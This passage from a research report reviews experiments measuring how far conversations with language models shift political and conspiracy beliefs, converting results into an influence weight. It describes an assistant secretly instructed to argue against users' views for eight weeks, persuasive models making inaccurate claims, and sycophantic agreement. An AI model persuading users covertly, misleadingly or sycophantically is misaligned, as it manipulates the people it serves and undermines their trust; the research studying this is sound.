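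In later simulations by Collins and colleagues, which *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) summarises, people did better if they learned for themselves whenever copying the AI failed. To do this, they have to notice the failure. People soon discover that an assistant gave them the wrong train time, but they may never find out that it left out the best argument against a policy.

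## How far a conversation with a language model moves people

Most of the examples so far have simply assumed an AI weight, w, of 0.1. Persuasion experiments offer a way to estimate it. Researchers ask people for their opinion on a scale, have them talk to a language model that argues for one side, and then ask again. If someone at 40 on a 100-point scale moves to 46 after an AI argues for 100, they have covered a tenth of the distance, so w = 0.1. In general,

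w = (opinion after − opinion before) / (position the AI argues for − opinion before)

For a given w, the size of the shift depends on where a person starts. With w = 0.1, someone who starts at 10 moves 9 points towards 100, while someone who starts at 80 moves 2.

The conversion has limits. People's answers vary a little when they're asked the same question twice, so most researchers subtract the change in a control group that talked about something else. The formula also treats the AI as holding the position 100, when it actually gave a series of reasons for a policy. An assistant that argued for a compromise at 60 might have more or less influence than the formula implies. Some experiments report only how many people support a policy, which isn't enough to work out w, because a move from 49 to 51 counts the same as a move from 0 to 100.

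### Policies, candidates and conspiracy theories

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, collected 76,977 responses from British adults who had discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models. The researchers told the models to persuade participants on 707 issues, chosen to balance left-wing and right-wing positions. Participants could stop after two turns but continued for seven on average, or about nine minutes. Their opinions shifted by an average of 9.4 points out of 100 compared with the control group. If the average participant started at 50, w was 0.19; it would be 0.16 for a starting average of 40 and 0.24 for one of 60.

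Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with people. The AI systems shifted opinions by 13.9 points. Ordinary people recruited online shifted them by 4.7, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, by 8.3. After about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, the debaters reached 9.7. The increase from 9.4 points in the earlier study to 13.9 in this one is weak evidence that models became more persuasive, because every AI in the later study used the strategy that had worked best in the earlier one, and the debaters had picked issues they expected to be easy to argue.

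Opinions about well-known politicians seem harder to move. Before the 2024 US presidential election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had 2,306 Americans talk to a chatbot that supported either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris (Scimex, *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*). The pro-Harris chatbot moved Trump supporters almost four points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris supporters a little over two points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland the shifts were about ten points (Brewminate). If a typical Trump supporter started at 10 on a 100-point scale from Trump to Harris, they moved about 4% of the remaining distance to the Harris end (w ≈ 0.04).

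In a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, conversations with a GPT-4 model reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, which have a reputation for being immune to argument. Each person described a conspiracy theory they believed and explained why, and the model then argued against it. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) replicated the result twice, with 2,193 people in total. In the first replication, average belief fell from 80.5 to 69.6 on a 100-point scale. In the second it fell from 80.5 to 65.9, compared with a fall of 1.4 points among people who discussed something unrelated, such as cats and dogs. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found a fall of 10 points, or 12%. Since the AI argues for 0, the percentage fall is an estimate of w. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they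 unfold using large language models* (2026) reports that the method also works on new theories, such as those that followed the assassination of Charlie Kirk.

| Experiment | Shift, in points out of 100 | Average distance from the AI's position | w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | 9.4 | 50* | 0.19 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | 13.9 | 50* | 0.28 |
| Lin and colleagues, Trump supporters | 4 | 90* | 0.04 |
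| Costello and colleagues, first replication | 10.9 | 80.5 | 0.14 |
| Costello and colleagues, second replication | 13.1 | 80.5 | 0.16 |
| Boissin and colleagues, conspiracy theories | 10 | 85 | 0.12 |

(An asterisk marks an assumed distance. The second replication's shift is relative to the control group.)

The value of 0.1 is therefore realistic, even a little low, for one conversation in which an AI tries to persuade someone about a policy.

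### Whether strong opponents move

The experiments show little sign of bounded confidence, which implies that people ignore an AI whose position is too far from their own. In the 2025 British experiments, people who initially disagreed with the AI's position moved by 15.2 points, compared with 9.4 points for all participants. If these opponents started at 25 on average, their w was 0.20, about the same as everyone else's. That fits DeGroot's rule, in which movement is proportional to distance. In the 2026 experiments, 48% of initial opponents ended up supporting the AI's position, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders. Costello and colleagues found that belief fell even among the fifth of participants who had been most certain of their conspiracy theory.

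*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) included a single openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. In that conversation, however, people with stronger initial opinions moved slightly less, if anything, though this depended on the method of analysis.

The straight line implies that if both sides in an election had partisan chatbots that reached voters at random, the chatbots would bring the two sides closer together. Take two voters at 0.1 and 0.9, with w = 0.04. If each talks to the other side's chatbot, they move to 0.136 and 0.864, and the gap between them shrinks by 0.072. If each talks to their own side's chatbot, they move to 0.096 and 0.904, and the gap grows by only 0.008. Lin and colleagues found the same pattern, in which chatbots only slightly strengthened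 the views of voters who already agreed with them. But voters who could choose would presumably talk mostly to the chatbot they agreed with.

A person may fail to respond to a distant opinion because they hear it and reject it, or because they never listen to it. Researchers who pay people to complete a conversation with an AI largely rule out the second possibility. They find that people who disagree with the AI often move toward its position after hearing its arguments. But someone who would otherwise have closed the window after one message still has, in practice, a confidence threshold, meaning a distance beyond which other opinions don't influence them.

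The averages also combine people who responded very differently. In the second replication by Costello and colleagues, 23% of people who had believed their theory ended up on the disbelieving side of the scale, compared with 1.5% of the control group. Such uneven responses can widen the spread of opinion. Suppose 100 people all start at 0.8 and an AI argues for 0. If everyone moves 16% of the way, they all end at 0.67. If instead 16 people are completely convinced and 84 don't move, the average is the same, but the standard deviation rises from 0 to 0.29. In the first replication, the standard deviation of belief rose from 15.6 points to 24.6. Part of this increase was inevitable, because only people who started in the upper half of the scale could take part.

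### Tailoring and facts

Two 2025 papers found little clear benefit from tailoring an AI's arguments to the individual, though many people fear that an AI that knows someone's age, politics and worries could find exactly the argument that will work on them. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tried three methods of tailoring. The simplest gave the model the participant's initial opinion and their explanation of it. The others trained models on this information plus nine demographic and political details. On average, tailoring added 0.43 points to the shift in opinion, and no method added more than 1 point in any of their studies. Telling the model to use facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with telling it only to be persuasive. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that messages tailored to the individual were not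 clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

But even a model that knows nothing about someone in advance can answer their objections. In the British experiments, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a fixed 200-word message. Costello and colleagues found that a single message responding to a person's own reasons had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation. So what people say about the issue may be much more useful to a persuader than their demographic profile.

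The amount of information seems to matter most. When Costello and colleagues told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by 3.8 points instead of 10.9. When they told it just to inform, belief fell by 11.6. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) limited an AI to the debaters' speed and about their message length. It then made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters.

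*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports an exception. The same instruction to use information, given to several models, made GPT-4.1 considerably less persuasive.

In the 2026 British experiments, inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart. In the 2025 experiments, the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions produced inaccurate claims 30% of the time, compared with 16% on average. David Rand, who worked on those experiments and on the election study, said in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission".

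If tailoring adds so little, a company that wanted to change public opinion could send everyone much the same arguments, which would tend to move people in the same direction. Personalisation is more likely to affect a population by changing which side the assistant takes with different users, as when a sycophantic assistant agrees with each of them.

### How much of the shift lasts

In the 2025 British experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month. Costello, Pennycook and Rand followed participants in their original conspiracy experiment for two months and reported that the reduction in belief lasted.

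Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) followed people for longer, and 2,782 participants rated their opinions again five to ten months after the conversations, usually close to ten. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. If the average participant started at 50, the AI's w fell from about 0.26 to 0.04.

These figures suggest that the effect fades quickly at first and then more slowly. If it had kept falling to 40% of its previous size every month, almost nothing would have remained after ten months, instead of about 15%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and issues. In terms of the Friedkin–Johnsen rule, a conversation may mostly change a person's current opinion and only slightly change the original one.

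Repeated conversations could sustain the shift. Suppose someone's original opinion is 0.4, an AI argues for 1 once a month with w = 0.2, and 40% of any shift remains by the following month. The first conversation moves them to 0.52. After many months, their opinion rises to 0.58 with each conversation and falls back to 0.47 before the next. Later conversations raise the peak much less than the first did, and the person never comes close to 1. This assumes that people respond to the tenth conversation as they did to the first, which none of these experiments tested.

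### Knowing or distrusting the source

People who know that an AI is trying to persuade them still change their minds. Participants in the election experiments knew this, according to Nature Asia (2025). Costello and colleagues warned one group that the AI would try to change their minds, and belief fell by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 without the warning. Chance could easily explain this difference, although the experiment could only have detected one of about 6 points or more. Boissin and colleagues told some participants that they were talking to an expert instead of an AI, and the effect was about the same. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, conclude that chatbots succeed despite being recognisable as AI.

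People with more general trust in AI are moved somewhat more. Across three experiments on conspiracy theories with 2,594 people, the effect of the conversation was about 2 points larger for each extra point of trust on a seven-point scale. But people whose trust was well below average still moved by 10.7 points.

Political distrust has a clearer effect. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. GPT-4.1 argued for the economists' view. The strongest of the bias warnings mentioned earlier included a photograph of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, with a politician from the opposing party. On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points without a warning and by 0.86 with the strongest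 one, so that warning reduced the AI's influence by 28%. People who read it also wrote more and argued back more during the conversation.

A reduction of this size would only slightly change the outcome of the oracle example. In that example, the two camps meet at 0.44 if everyone has a w of 0.1, and at 0.67 if D and E ignore the assistant completely. If a warning reduces w by 28% for D and E only, the camps meet at 0.47. Years of partisan attacks on a chatbot might lower trust much further than one paragraph and a photograph, and could also lead people to stop using it.

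### Chatbots that only discuss

All these models had instructions to change people's minds. Most people who ask an assistant about politics get an explanation instead, which could affect them quite differently.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tested six models as discussion partners, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, and compared them against the deliberative poll, a method the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced information, let them discuss it in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. The change in average opinion is meant to show how public opinion would shift if people had time to consider an issue properly.

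The experiment covered 65 policy proposals from four American deliberative polls, on subjects such as voting reform, energy, taxes and the regulation of chatbots. Three quarters of the 4,088 American participants discussed one group of related proposals with a model for about ten minutes, and the rest talked to a model about travel. The models were not instructed to favour any side.

Average opinions moved, generally in the same direction as in the deliberative polls. The control group showed no such pattern. The correlation doesn't show that the shifts were equally large or that people changed their minds for the same reasons. The six models had very similar effects, so people who used different assistants would have moved in much the same direction on these proposals.

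Disagreement did not shrink, however. The next table gives the changes on the questions' scale from 0 to 10.

| Measure | Deliberative polls | Conversations with a model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation, US political issues | −0.13 | +0.11 |
| Standard deviation, chatbot policy | −0.13 | +0.10 |
| Gap between Democrats' and Republicans' averages | −0.31 | +0.03 |

The standard deviation rose by only about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, which did not differ reliably from the change in the control group. The safest interpretation is that the conversations shifted opinion somewhat overall but did not make opinions more alike or bring the parties closer.

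Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that sycophancy may be the reason, since a chatbot is more likely to tell people what they want to hear than a political opponent is. Participants in a deliberative poll also meet people from the other side, whereas a chatbot can only describe them. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) notes that even human deliberation has no guaranteed effect on the spread of opinion, which sometimes rose and sometimes fell in earlier studies.

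Conlon and Schwardmann, by contrast, found that ordinary conversations brought people with opposite leanings closer together, though mostly on questions outside party politics. They measured the gap between two groups, which can shrink while opinions within each group spread out. The two results are compatible, but they leave uncertain how an ordinary assistant affects political disagreement.

### Eight weeks of ordinary use

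The most realistic test of deliberate persuasion is the field experiment by Velez and colleagues, which ended in autumn 2026. They built an assistant with web search, voice and a phone app, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. The voters used it for four weeks, so that they would get to know and trust it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to use different versions for eight weeks.

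One version had secret instructions to argue against the user's existing view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The others behaved normally. At the end, some users of the normal versions had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income, like the conversations in the survey experiments.

| Treatment | Shift in standard deviations | Shift on a five-point scale | Change in support for a $1,500 monthly income |
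|---|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 0.034 | 0.05 | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 0.49 | 21 percentage points |

(The last column counts shifts in the direction the AI argued for.)

A five-point scale has four steps, so 0.49 points is about 12% of its length and 0.05 points is about 1%. If people started three quarters of the scale away from the AI's position, w was 0.16 for the open conversation and about 0.02 for all eight weeks of hidden persuasion. In the shared-oracle example, people with a stubbornness of 0.05 came together when w was 0.1. With w at 0.02, the gap between the camps would settle at 0.43, and they would never influence each other.

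The assistant had few chances to persuade. It mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to it never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. The lack of chances explains only part of why opinions shifted so little. The hidden instructions raised the share of people who heard an argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If each of these additional people had moved as far as people did in the open conversation, the average shift would have been 0.18 standard deviations, about five times what the researchers found.

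The arguments were also weaker. Sentences mentioning basic income totaled about 54 words in a typical conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. People whose habits gave the assistant more openings heard more than twice as many arguments but were no more persuaded. There was also no clear sign that the effect built up from week to week.

Users with the persuasive version were slightly more likely to say that the assistant was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. A company whose assistant argued more openly might influence each user more but lose more users.

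Velez and colleagues also tested whether their instructions to the assistant could change attitudes when people did discuss the subject. During the first four weeks, they paid participants to talk to the assistant about social media, and told some versions of the assistant to present social media favourably. Attitudes moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

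### What paid attention does to the estimates

Survey experiments assign people to conversations and measure how far their opinions move. Outside an experiment, the effect on a population also depends on how many people choose to have such conversations. In late September 2026, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, according to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues. At that rate, someone who has ten conversations a week would discuss an election about once every 20 weeks. People who raise politics are probably more interested in it than average, and their opinions tend to be harder to change.

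Paid participants may also differ from other people. Many people in the 2026 British experiments took part in several sessions, and their conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. People who would refuse to discuss politics with a stranger or a machine for that long might respond differently, but surveys of volunteers can't measure how.

Comparisons between treatments in the same experiment are more reliable than the absolute size of each effect, because participants are similarly attentive to both treatments. Chen and colleagues found that conversations with four models raised support for letting immigrants who are in the country illegally pay lower in-state college fees by 20 percentage points, while a short campaign video raised it by 13.5. This is reasonable evidence that a chatbot persuades a captive audience better than an advertisement does. Chatbots might not have more influence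 on an election, though, because a campaign can show an advertisement to people who never asked for it, while an assistant usually reaches only people who ask it a question.

The estimates from these experiments could be too low. People may trust a familiar assistant that remembers them more than a chatbot in a survey, and four weeks of use may not be long enough to show this. A company could also train its model to persuade, which Velez and colleagues did not do, or make it favour biased sources when it searches the web. But Velez and colleagues chose an issue on which few Americans have firm views, and they expect even smaller effects on more divisive issues.
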